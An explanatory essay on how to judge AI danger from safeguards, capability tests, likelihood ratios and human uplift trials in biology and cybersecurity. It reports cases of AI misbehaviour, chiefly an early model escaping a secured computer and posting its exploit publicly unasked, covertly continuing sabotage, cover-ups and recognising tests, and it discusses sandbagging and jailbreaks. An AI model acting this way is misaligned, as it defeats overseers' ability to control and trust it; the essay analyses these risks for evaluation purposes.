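A highly capable model may pose much less danger than its scores suggest if barriers keep its skills from causing harm. AISI removed several such barriers for Zero Energy. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models' safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and some of the usual Windows protections were missing. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the computers on the network's edge.

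A real attacker would have to get past the developer's safeguards and monitoring, find a way into the network, and avoid or outpace the network's defenders. OpenAI says the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests than the version AISI tested. A perfect score on Zero Energy is therefore compatible with fairly low risk from the public version. How low that risk is depends on how well the safeguards work, which the test did not measure.

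Other barriers are independent of the developer. In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued in March 2024 that, with a few exceptions, people can't judge a model's safety without specifying where and how it will be used. They give the example of phishing. A phishing email may look like any other email that asks the reader to click on a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model doesn't have access to when it writes the email. The only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails. Email scanners and lists of malicious addresses can do better because they can be used to check where the link goes.

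In another of their examples, a missing physical step blocks a skill. They wrote that information about creating pathogens was already on the internet, and that the hard parts for a would-be bioterrorist were obtaining materials, doing the laboratory work and spreading the result. But such a barrier can weaken. In December 2025 the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them.

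In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. A sharper objection came from a reader commenting on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published the original essay, who wrote that the essay conflates the claim that a model's properties aren't enough to ensure safety with the claim that they can't pose a safety problem. Another reader asked what would happen if a model did something malicious without anyone asking. Narayanan and Kapoor had limited their essay mainly to misuse and thought their argument applied less strongly to accidents. The Hugging Face breach supports that caution, because it depended on both the agents' propensity and a failure of their surroundings.

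Their view also raises a concern about misuse, because a model kept safe only by its surroundings stops being safe when they change. Every system that AISI had tested by December 2025 was still vulnerable to some way round its safeguards. Between model generations, the time AISI's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting past a model's safety rules, had risen roughly 40-fold, from minutes to several hours, but a delay of several hours would not stop a determined criminal.

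Theft of a model's weights would remove most of the barriers at once. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't filter requests or suspend accounts. Some safeguards are built into the weights, but a thief could try to train those safeguards away. AISI found that removing hazardous material from the training data of openly available biological models was effective, though the protection might not survive further training.

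Other developers may also catch up without stealing anything. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. At that pace, even perfect safeguards on the best closed model would delay wider access to its skills by only a few months. The delay is still valuable if people use it to strengthen defences at the point of attack, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

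### The mountaineering guide

Anthropic described Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model it had released, on essentially every dimension it could measure, and also as the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. To explain how both could be true, the company compared the model to a mountaineering guide. A seasoned guide may be more careful than a novice and still put her clients in greater danger, because people hire her for harder climbs and she can take them to the most dangerous parts.

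Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice guide makes a serious mistake on 1 trip in 100, but only leads walks on hills where 1 such mistake in 1,000 is fatal. A seasoned guide makes a serious mistake on 1 trip in 500, but leads trips on cliffs where 1 such mistake in 20 is fatal. She makes serious mistakes one-fifth as often, but 1 in 10,000 of her trips ends in a death, compared with 1 in 100,000 of the novice's.

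A skilled model can do more harm when it acts on a bad intention or a dangerous misunderstanding, and it often uses methods that ordinary users find hard to follow. Because it usually does well, people also give it more freedom and check on it less, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos Preview. During one test, a simulated user asked an early version of that model to escape from a secured computer and send a message to a researcher. It did both, then posted details of its exploit on several public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not know how risky these early versions were when it first used them inside the company.

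A guide can decline to take clients up the cliff, so the extra risk is not inevitable, though the comparison can make it sound that way. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) object that a client chooses to climb, whereas the public is more like the passengers on an aircraft whose engine is the AI. They are right that a failure could hurt people who never chose to use the model. This changes who bears the risk, and perhaps who should have a say in it, but the risk is calculated in the same way for passengers as for climbers.

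Their evidence about the model's behaviour is more troublesome for Anthropic. Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of the transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, so its good conduct there may not carry over fully to ordinary use. AISI found that the model did not start sabotage on its own. But when AISI placed it partway through an act of sabotage, it continued twice as often as its predecessors did, usually covertly. If Mythos Preview behaves worse than earlier models in some situations, some of its extra risk may come from propensity, and Anthropic's explanation is incomplete.

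A model can pose a greater risk than any earlier model and still pose a small one. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) put the overall risk of serious harm from Mythos Preview's own misaligned actions at "very low, but higher than for previous models".

### How capability, propensity, access and safeguards combine

To reach that estimate, Anthropic considered separately whether the model would attempt a harmful action and whether the attempt would succeed despite monitoring and security. Misuse works differently because a person supplies the intention. In simplified form:

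expected harm from misuse = attempts by people with access × chance that safeguards fail × chance that the attack then succeeds because of the model × severity

expected harm from misbehaviour = tasks people give the model × chance that it attempts something harmful × chance that the attempt succeeds despite the controls × severity

Because the terms multiply, one close to zero can keep the total low even if the others are large. A very capable model can therefore pose little danger if it has strong safeguards or its user lacks a laboratory. But a low rate of harmful behavior may still mean many harmful attempts if the model is used heavily. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups by early versions of Mythos Preview in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its coding tool. If a model tried something harmful in one task in a million, and people gave it 100 million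 tasks, it would try about 100 times.

Capability affects each kind of harm differently. In misuse, it affects whether the model can supply what the attacker lacks. In misbehaviour, it makes an attempt more likely to succeed and can make the result more severe. In honest mistakes, such as deleting the wrong database, a more capable model usually makes fewer errors, but people may also trust it with more important databases.

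The terms also affect one another. A more capable model attracts more users, receives more permissions and may be better at getting around its controls. If a developer halves a model's tendency to misbehave and staff respond by giving it three times as many tasks, the expected harm rises by half, assuming the other terms stay the same.

Withholding a model from the public mainly reduces the number of people who could misuse it. It does much less to prevent misbehaviour by the model itself if the developer's staff keep using it. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents with Mythos Preview during internal use, and the Hugging Face breach began in one of OpenAI's internal tests. Preventing such harms depends on the model's permissions, isolation and monitoring inside the company, and a decision not to release the model may not improve these.

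## What capability tests can and cannot show about danger

The task in a capability test is usually much easier than causing the harm that worries people, because testers would not have a model break into a real hospital's network. A score is therefore evidence of danger only given an assumption about how the task relates to the harm.

Suppose a town wants to know whether a locksmith could burgle its bank. It could look up her school grades, give her a written exam on locks, watch her open a lock on a workbench, or build a copy of the bank and ask her to break in. The copy would cost far more than the exam, but the town would have to guess much less.

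### From exam questions to full attacks

Tests of AI models cover a similar range:

| Kind of test | Example | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| General benchmark | Questions in mathematics, programming and general knowledge | Whether the model can do the dangerous task at all |
| Knowledge test in a hazardous field | Questions about viruses or network security | Whether the model can apply the knowledge, and whether attackers lack it |
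| Hands-on task | Writing an exploit for a program with a known kind of flaw | Whether real targets are like the test, and who would do the rest of the attack |
| Limit eval | Guiding an amateur through a harmless task as hard as making a weapon | Whether the result would hold outside the test, and who would get access |

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) uses knowledge tests and hands-on tasks. In cybersecurity, models answer questions, solve hacking puzzles and write working exploits. For chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, they recall facts, explain what causes a hazardous phenomenon, and design a synthesis procedure.

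A high score on a knowledge test does not by itself show that a model is dangerous. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reports that leading models now score higher than its human experts. One of its tests covers the practical knowledge of virology that people usually pick up in a laboratory. But the experts can also do the laboratory work. To conclude from the scores that a model could help a beginner make a virus, one must also assume that the beginner mainly lacks knowledge, would know what to ask, and could put the answers into practice.

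Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, uses the term *limit evals* for the hardest tests that anyone could, in principle, run and use for important decisions. In his example, the model guides an amateur all the way through a safe task that is as difficult as producing a chemical or biological weapon. Since that would be slow and expensive, he suggests also using limit evals to help design cheaper tests. If a model can't answer questions that anyone guiding the amateur would have to answer, it would presumably fail the limit eval.

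Failing a simple capability test can be evidence that a model isn't dangerous, but passing one doesn't show that it is. A locksmith who fails the written exam probably couldn't burgle a bank, but most locksmiths who pass it couldn't either. Failure is also informative only if the harm requires the ability the test measures, and some burglars would fail a written exam. Models' abilities are so uneven that a developer can't simply assume this requirement holds.

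Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that easy tests were reassuring because models did badly on them, but that once models did well, the tests would neither reassure nor clearly indicate danger. Even a model that passes a limit eval has only succeeded in a controlled environment. AISI's demanding Zero Energy test, for example, had no security team watching for intruders.

### General capability as a screen

General benchmarks have a more modest use in METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, wrote this template for developers whose models are not yet among the best. A developer that adopts it may treat a model as posing no catastrophic risk as long as three conditions hold:

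- The model scores below a General Capability Threshold on ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.
- It scores below Pre-Hazard Thresholds on cheap tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research.
- Nobody has specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

If any condition fails, the developer must run full tests for hazardous capabilities. METR's template leaves the threshold values blank but provides scores for comparison. On ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, human experts score 79 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 57.4 per cent. The template places the threshold well below both scores.

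When a model crosses the general threshold, its developer has a strong reason to test it further but not enough evidence to announce that it is dangerous. Suppose 5 out of 100 models could help somebody make a weapon, and a developer sets the threshold low enough that all 5 score above it, along with 45 harmless models. Any model below the threshold is then safe in this respect, but a model above it has only a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous.

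The condition about training data exists because a general screen can miss specialised models. The drug-discovery software that proposed deadly compounds, for example, would have stayed below the general threshold. Epoch AI similarly warns that a highly specialised model may score low on its index of general capability despite being very capable in its field.

Microsoft also treats results on tests of general abilities, such as reasoning, planning and software engineering, as "leading indicators" of high-risk capabilities, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). It uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70 per cent, since a test that every strong model passes can't show which ones need closer examination.

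A screen of this kind depends on general and hazardous abilities being correlated. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found that they were, among the chat models of the time. They combined 12 ordinary benchmarks into a single capability score and compared it with the models' accuracy on questions about hazardous subjects. The rank correlation, which is 1 if both scores put the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated, was 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. This fits a wider pattern. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 between pairs from different categories.

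These correlations are high, but they offer little to a critic who demands proof of general power. A rank correlation reflects the order of the models, not how capable they are. It could be perfect even if the best model were harmless or the worst were dangerous. Ren and colleagues also measured the models' knowledge, not whether the models could do anything with it.

The correlations also depend on how widely the tested models vary. Ren and colleagues' sample ran from a very small Qwen model to one of the strongest downloadable models of early 2024, and Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. Among the leading models of a single month, a slightly higher general score may be a very poor guide to which is better at hacking. Correlations from small samples can also be unreliable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit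 of safety tests for AI agents, the correlation between general knowledge and one safety measure fell from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with 20.

### Successes and failures

If a model completes a task in a test, it can do that task under those conditions. A failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers gave it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound.

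A model's first test result can fall far short of its best performance, as happened with CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests that Meta released in 2024. Some of the tests involved buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data to a block of memory than the block can hold. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 out of 1 on these. Meta's researchers concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence.

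Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, thought the conditions were unrealistically hard. The model received a whole program and had to reply with one input that would break it, without writing out any reasoning. They let it reason at length, gave it a debugger and a way to run its own code, and let it correct itself when an input failed. GPT-4 Turbo then scored 0.71 with one attempt and 1.00 with ten. Under the original conditions, it had scored only 0.20 even with 20 attempts, so repeated attempts alone don't explain the improvement. A sentence telling the model to find a flaw and exploit it also raised the score of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, with 20 attempts, from 0.26 to 0.72.

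GPT-4 Turbo's score of 0.05 was far below the limit of its ability. But Glazunov and Brand thought that such tools still needed substantial progress before they could have much effect on security researchers' daily work. The tests always contained a flaw, and the model always reached it in the same way, whereas much of the work in a large real program is finding the right place to look. Meta's conclusion about danger may therefore have been correct, even though the score was poor evidence for it.

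Successes can also mislead. In another part of CyberSecEval 2, the model had to crash programs, some of which had an unintended shortcut that made them much easier to crash. When Glazunov and Brand removed the shortcut, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55. The higher score did show that the model could crash the programs with the shortcut, but it exaggerated how well the model would do without it.

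A developer that wants to treat a model's failure at a task as evidence that the model can't do it has to work much harder. In its template, METR asks the developer to make the kind of effort that a malicious person with a full copy of the model might make, and to show that the task is still "robustly not doable." That effort includes training the model to attempt harmful tasks, finding the best instructions and tools, and perhaps having several copies work together.

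Barnett and Thiergart accept that capability testing can, in principle, work for misuse, because testers only need to be better than the attackers. Testers who can switch off a model's refusals and train it further have an advantage over an ordinary criminal. They may have no advantage over a government's hackers, and they lose much of their advantage over anyone who steals the weights.

Even if testers can bring out more of a model's abilities than human attackers could, that isn't enough to rule out harm that the model causes on its own initiative. The model might use abilities that nobody managed to bring out in testing, or deliberately do badly on the test, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Further training may overcome sandbagging on tasks that people can demonstrate, such as exploiting known flaws, but not on a kind of attack that nobody has thought of.

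### Scores without explanations

A test report should explain why its scores support its conclusion, and in 2025 the leading developers often failed to do this. OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting for its model o3, which matched or clearly beat human experts on three. But the company described its models as only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. It didn't explain how it reached that conclusion or what scores would have led to a different one.

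Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro in this area, without comparing the results with people's. For AI research, the company used only one test. It first reported a score of about 0.15, then later recalculated the score as about 0.72 by allowing for several attempts. A reader who saw only the lower figure would have thought the model much less capable.

Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities but that Claude Sonnet 4 was below the thresholds of concern, and it repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable. METR's template lets a developer argue that a model lacks a capability by comparing it with a model already tested. But this only works if the stronger model turned out to be safe, because if the stronger model may exceed a threshold, the weaker one may too.

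The same standard should apply to warnings. If an expert-level score on a knowledge test doesn't show that a model is dangerous when its developer wants to release it, it doesn't show that when the developer wants to warn people either. In either case, the developer needs to say what else it is assuming.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is more explicit. Reflection, which developed Beam, explains that a "Limited" rating in cybersecurity means the model doesn't materially shift the balance between attack and defence, or materially expand the threat beyond that posed by similar open-weight models. The hacking challenges come from an outside company, Irregular, which doesn't publish them, so the model can't have memorised the solutions. Reflection also discloses that it had not tuned the software around the model for cybersecurity, which is a reason to think Beam could do better than its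 scores, though it doesn't show by how much.

### What a clean result is worth

Probability theory can help with the question of how much a failed test should reassure anyone. A *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false)

A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 does neither. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 50 per cent belief has odds of 1. Multiplying the odds by the ratio gives the updated odds.

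Suppose somebody thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model can write working exploits. A test shows a false success for 5 per cent of models that can't. How often it reveals the ability in models that can depends on the elicitation:

| Elicitation | Chance that the test reveals a real ability | Belief after a success | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90% | 95% | 10% |
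| Weak | 20% | 80% | 46% |

With weak elicitation, the likelihood ratio for a failure is 0.80 ÷ 0.95, or 0.84, so the failure is only weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. With strong elicitation it is 0.10 ÷ 0.95, or 0.11, which is good evidence. Barnett and Thiergart are right that no failure proves an upper bound, but some failures are much more informative than others. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from the research group of the company APIsec, recommends trying a test on a model known to have the ability. She writes that developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them.

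Kaur's main calculation is about a different kind of test, in which testers send a model many harmful requests and count the harmful answers. The result depends on both what the model can do and how reliably it refuses. She compares two hypotheses: that the model's risk is elevated, with a harm rate p₁ per request, and that it is acceptable, with a lower rate p₀.

At a harm rate of p, each answer has a 1 − p chance of being harmless. If the answers are independent, the chance that all n of them are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The likelihood ratio for a clean sheet is therefore:

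(1 − p₁)ⁿ ÷ (1 − p₀)ⁿ = [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ

For exactly one harmful answer, one factor of 1 − p changes to p, and that answer could be any of the n. The chance is n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The n cancels out of the ratio:

(p₁/p₀) × [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ⁻¹

Kaur uses 520 requests, the size of a popular test set called AdvBench, and an acceptable rate that is half the elevated one:

| Harm rates | Result | Chance if risk is elevated | Chance if risk is acceptable | Likelihood ratio | A 50% belief in elevated risk becomes |
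|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% or 0.05% | No harmful answers | 59.4% | 77.1% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | One harmful answer | 30.9% | 20.1% | 1.54 | 61% |
| 1% or 0.5% | No harmful answers | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 1% or 0.5% | One harmful answer | 2.8% | 19.3% | 0.15 | 13% |

If the riskier model gives harmful answers to 1 in 1,000 requests, seeing none in 520 requests is weak evidence of safety, because even that model would produce none more often than not. Seeing one is somewhat stronger evidence for the riskier hypothesis. If the rate is 1 in 100, the riskier model should give about five harmful answers in 520 requests, so seeing none would be surprising. Seeing one would also favour the safer hypothesis, though less strongly, because it is fewer than expected under either hypothesis.

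Enough good answers can sometimes outweigh a bad one, contrary to the popular view, but a long clean record does not always show that a model is safe. The rarer the harm, the more requests testers need. To cut the odds of elevated risk to a tenth of their starting value, they need 458 clean answers if the elevated rate is 1 in 100, but about 46,000 if it is 1 in 10,000.

If all 520 answers in a test are harmless, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of harmful answers is below 0.57 per cent, or about 1 in 174. That limit would be low enough for a minor harm such as rude jokes. But if people sent the model a million requests of the same kind, it would still allow about 5,700 harmful answers.

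These calculations assume that the answers are independent. Test designers often write many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one is likely to refuse the others. If the requests come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, Kaur's correction divides the number of requests by 3.4, so 520 requests count as about 153 independent ones. The likelihood ratio for a test with no failures then rises from 0.77 to roughly 0.93.

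A model that recognises tests breaks the assumption more badly, because that one judgement may determine all 520 answers. Suppose the model has a 50 per cent chance of recognising the test, whether its risk is elevated or acceptable, and behaves perfectly if it does. With harm rates of 1 and 0.5 per cent, the ratio for a perfect record then rises from 0.07 to about 0.94, so the record is almost worthless as evidence. If only the riskier model had that chance of recognising the test, the ratio would be nearly 7, and a perfect record would point towards elevated risk.

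Kaur admits that the mathematics is elementary and that the harm rates are assumptions. Developers can use the formulas to calculate how many requests a test needs for a clean result to be informative, but not to calculate how dangerous a model is, because researchers have hardly measured the rates for catastrophic harms. Even with enough requests, a clean result applies only to requests like those in the test.

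### Danger claims that a test can support

A capability test comes closest to supporting a danger claim on its own when it covers nearly every step needed to cause the harm. If a model takes over a realistic, well-defended copy of a company's network without human help, we need few further assumptions to conclude that someone with unrestricted access to the model could take over a similar real network. A test of exploit writing gives less support because an attacker also has to find a weakness to exploit, as Epoch AI points out.

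Tests of biological capability usually leave out more of the steps that lead to harm, because a person also has to obtain materials and work with them. A high score can support the claim that a model contains the knowledge needed to make something dangerous, but showing that the model would enable a beginner to make it also requires evidence about beginners, such as an uplift study.

To show that a model adds danger, the developer must also test the tools that attackers already have. A score of 90 per cent on a hacking test could mean a great deal if the best model already available scores 20 per cent, but very little if a free model scores 88. The developer can use the same test for this comparison, but must run it under comparable conditions, with equally good elicitation for every model.

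A claim that the public version of a model is dangerous needs evidence about its safeguards as well as its capabilities. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured 12 commercial models on hazardous chemical and biological knowledge, on how well they resisted repeated attempts to extract harmful content, and on how usable that content was when the attempts succeeded. The three measures were only weakly to moderately correlated (about 0.33 to 0.56), and these estimates are uncertain because they come from just 12 models. Models with similar knowledge could still differ markedly in how well they resisted. Testing a version without refusals can show a developer what someone who stole the weights might get from the model, but not what an ordinary customer could get from the public version.

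If the warning is that a model may do harm without being asked, a high capability score is even less informative. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general capability and their tendency to avoid dangerous actions, so neither strong nor weak models can be presumed well behaved. Evaluators have to observe what a model does when it has the opportunity to misbehave. Barnett and Thiergart discuss honeypots, situations in which a model could do harm apparently without being caught. A model that does the harm has shown that it can misbehave, but one that doesn't may have detected the test.

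## What uplift studies measure

An uplift study measures how much a model helps people by comparing people who have it with people who don't. A capability test leaves out the user, but a warning about misuse is partly a claim about that person, who may ask poor questions, believe wrong answers or make mistakes in the lab.

Suppose the bookshop in the locksmith's town starts selling a manual on opening locks. An expert could check every page for errors, but even a flawless manual might not help a clumsy burglar. To find out whether it helps burglars, the town would have to give it to some amateurs and see which locks they could open.

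### How a trial works

The town would go through four steps:

1. It recruits people like the ones it fears, so amateurs rather than locksmiths.
2. It tosses a coin for each person to decide who gets the manual and who gets only the library and the internet. If people chose for themselves, keen hobbyists might pick the manual, and they would do better anyway.
3. It sets a safe stand-in for the crime, such as a practice lock of the same type as the bank's.
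4. It compares how many people in each group open the lock, preferably with judges who don't know who had the manual.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend adding a condition in which the model works alone. Without it, researchers can't tell whether people and the model achieved a result together or the people just copied the model's answer. They also want evidence that a stand-in task predicts results on similar tasks, since researchers can't ethically check it against the real crime. They suggest that scores on the stand-in task should explain more than a quarter of the variation in those results, a standard that a task could meet with nearly three-quarters of the variation unexplained.

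The result also depends on which tools the comparison group can use. If that group has the internet but no AI, the trial measures how much AI helps beyond internet access alone. It doesn't measure how much more this year's model helps than last year's.

### Ratios and differences

*Absolute uplift* is the success rate with the model minus the success rate without it. *Relative uplift* is the first rate divided by the second. Suppose 1 in 1,000 amateurs can open a bank lock with library books, and 5 in 1,000 can with the manual. The relative uplift is 5, but the absolute uplift is 0.4 percentage points. If the manual raises success with bicycle locks from 40 to 60 per cent, the relative uplift is 1.5 and the absolute uplift is 20 points. If 10,000 people try each kind of lock, the manual adds 40 opened bank locks and 2,000 opened bicycle locks.

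Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it allows comparisons between tasks scored in different ways. When nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, and they treat this as a sign that the model has given people a new ability. That is reasonable if the true success rate without the model is zero. But if the true rate is 10 per cent, a group of 10 people still has a 35 per cent chance of no successes (0.9¹⁰), so the ratio can be infinite just because the sample is small.

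A third measure, the odds ratio, is easy to mistake for relative uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes novices with language models as 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet, but 4.16 is the odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, so the relative uplift was about 3.4 and the absolute uplift about 12 percentage points.

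### Trials with written answers

Most public trials concern biological weapons, and most of them test what people can write down. In January 2024 OpenAI published a study in which 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students answered questions about creating a biological threat. Some used only the internet, and others also used a research version of GPT-4 with fewer guardrails. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could fairly easily have produced it. The study is now mainly of historical interest because GPT-4 is so old.

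Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial that Anthropic ran for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

Anthropic compared the result with the threshold for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its name for a stricter set of safeguards. The threshold is whether a model could significantly help individuals make or obtain such weapons and use them. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift as notable. In its *System card* (2025), Anthropic concluded from this and other tests that it could not rule out uplift at the ASL-3 level, and it released the model with the stricter safeguards. With so few people in each group,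 one or two talented planners could have moved the average. The trial also tested only planning, so it didn't show whether anybody could have carried out a plan.

Zhang and colleagues gave people more time and a choice of models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without the models. Another 47, with scientific or technical backgrounds, did programming and longer problems either with the models or without them. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. The novices with models did better than those without on seven of eight sets of tasks. Four of the sets had expert scores for comparison, and on three of these the novices with models also beat the experts, who had no AI.

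The exception was a long virology problem for which the participants received the key scientific paper. The group without models scored 58 per cent and the group with models 53 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that handing out the paper removed much of the searching that a model would have helped with. Some participants had tested language models before, so they may have been better at using them than a typical malicious beginner.

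### Trials in a laboratory

Written answers may not be enough to teach laboratory skills. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* describes how students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to move a liquid properly with a pipette, a precise eye dropper. They learn by practising next to somebody who already knows how. Researchers call such skill tacit knowledge because it is hard to put into words.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reserves "real uplift" for cases where AI makes an untrained person competent at a complex task in the real world. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no experience of this kind of work tried to insert a piece of DNA into harmless bacteria and get them to make a small protein. Some could use only the internet, while the others could also use OpenAI's o1. The group with o1 did somewhat better, but ten people are too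 few to distinguish a modest benefit from luck.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they tried to make was harmless and carried a fluorescent protein. Participants received safety training but no instructions for the tasks, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

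All participants could search the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had submitted them. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the trial. It advised on the design but had no authority over it.

The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. 5.2 per cent of the group with models did, against 6.6 per cent of the group without. On other measures the models seemed to help a little. In the group with models, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent in the other group, and they finished this task about six days earlier. The group with models also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers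 tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people went through all the steps, and anyone who got ahead early would tend to stay ahead.

Here are some of the results from both 2026 studies side by side:

| Task | Without models | With models | Absolute uplift | Relative uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions (Zhang and colleagues) | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 points | 5.4 |
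| Questions about human pathogens (Zhang and colleagues) | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 points | 4.0 |
| Growing cells (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.5 points | 1.25 |
| All three core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |

### Nine people who finished

The percentages for the core tasks depend on the results of very few people. Four of the 77 people with models completed the tasks, as did five of the 76 without. If two more people with models had finished, their group's success rate would have been 7.8 per cent, higher than that of the group without.

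We can work out how much these nine people should change anyone's mind. If the models make no difference, about half of the people who finish should come from each group. If they double a person's chance of finishing, about two-thirds should come from the group with models. The likelihood ratio, explained in connection with capability tests, then gives the following:

| Effect of the models on the chance of finishing | Share of finishers expected from the group with models | Chance that exactly 4 of 9 come from it | A 50% belief in this effect, rather than none, becomes |
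|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 24% | – |
| Twice as high | 67% | 10% | 29% |
| Five times as high | 84% | 0.7% | 3% |

So the trial is strong evidence against a fivefold uplift for these people and models, but only modest evidence against a doubling. Someone who was fairly sure beforehand that the models would double novices' success could reasonably still think that likely.

Hong and colleagues had expected the tasks to be much easier. They chose the number of participants on the assumption that 18.8 per cent would finish without models and 40.4 per cent with them. In the internet group, only 6.6 per cent finished. They calculate that, at that rate, they had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would be a rise to about 12 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the rate, to 13.2 per cent, they would have needed roughly 350 people in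 each group.

The researchers also combined all five of the trial's tasks, including pipetting and a final measurement of genetic material, in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a single typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes a small handicap, no effect and a more than twofold gain. For the whole sequence of tasks, their estimate is 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Because they chose this analysis after the main one had proved uninformative, it deserves less weight than one they had specified in advance.

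"No significant difference" can therefore mean different things. Vaccaro and colleagues want anyone who claims a model is safe to set a limit in advance and show that the uplift falls below it. Roughly speaking, a trial like this one would pass if the limit were fivefold and fail if it were twofold. They also point out that missing a dangerous effect does more harm than a false alarm, so researchers should plan for a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would worry them.

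### Expert scores and novice results

METR (2026) notes that o3 had outscored 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Participants in Hong and colleagues' study could use o3, among other models, but the researchers measured no uplift on the core tasks. They could easily have missed an uplift, which is part of the explanation, but there are also good reasons to expect a real gap between a model's test scores and the uplift it gives people.

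Experts write the questions used to test models, in technical language and with the relevant facts included. A beginner trying to work out why their cell culture died may not know which facts to give the model, and may not recognise a bad answer. Even on written questions, with no lab work involved, people using models often did worse than the models did alone. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49 per cent alone, while Zhang and colleagues' novices scored 25 per cent with the help of models.

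Tacit knowledge also accounts for some of the gap. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' study rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video can show how to hold a pipette or what healthy cells look like.

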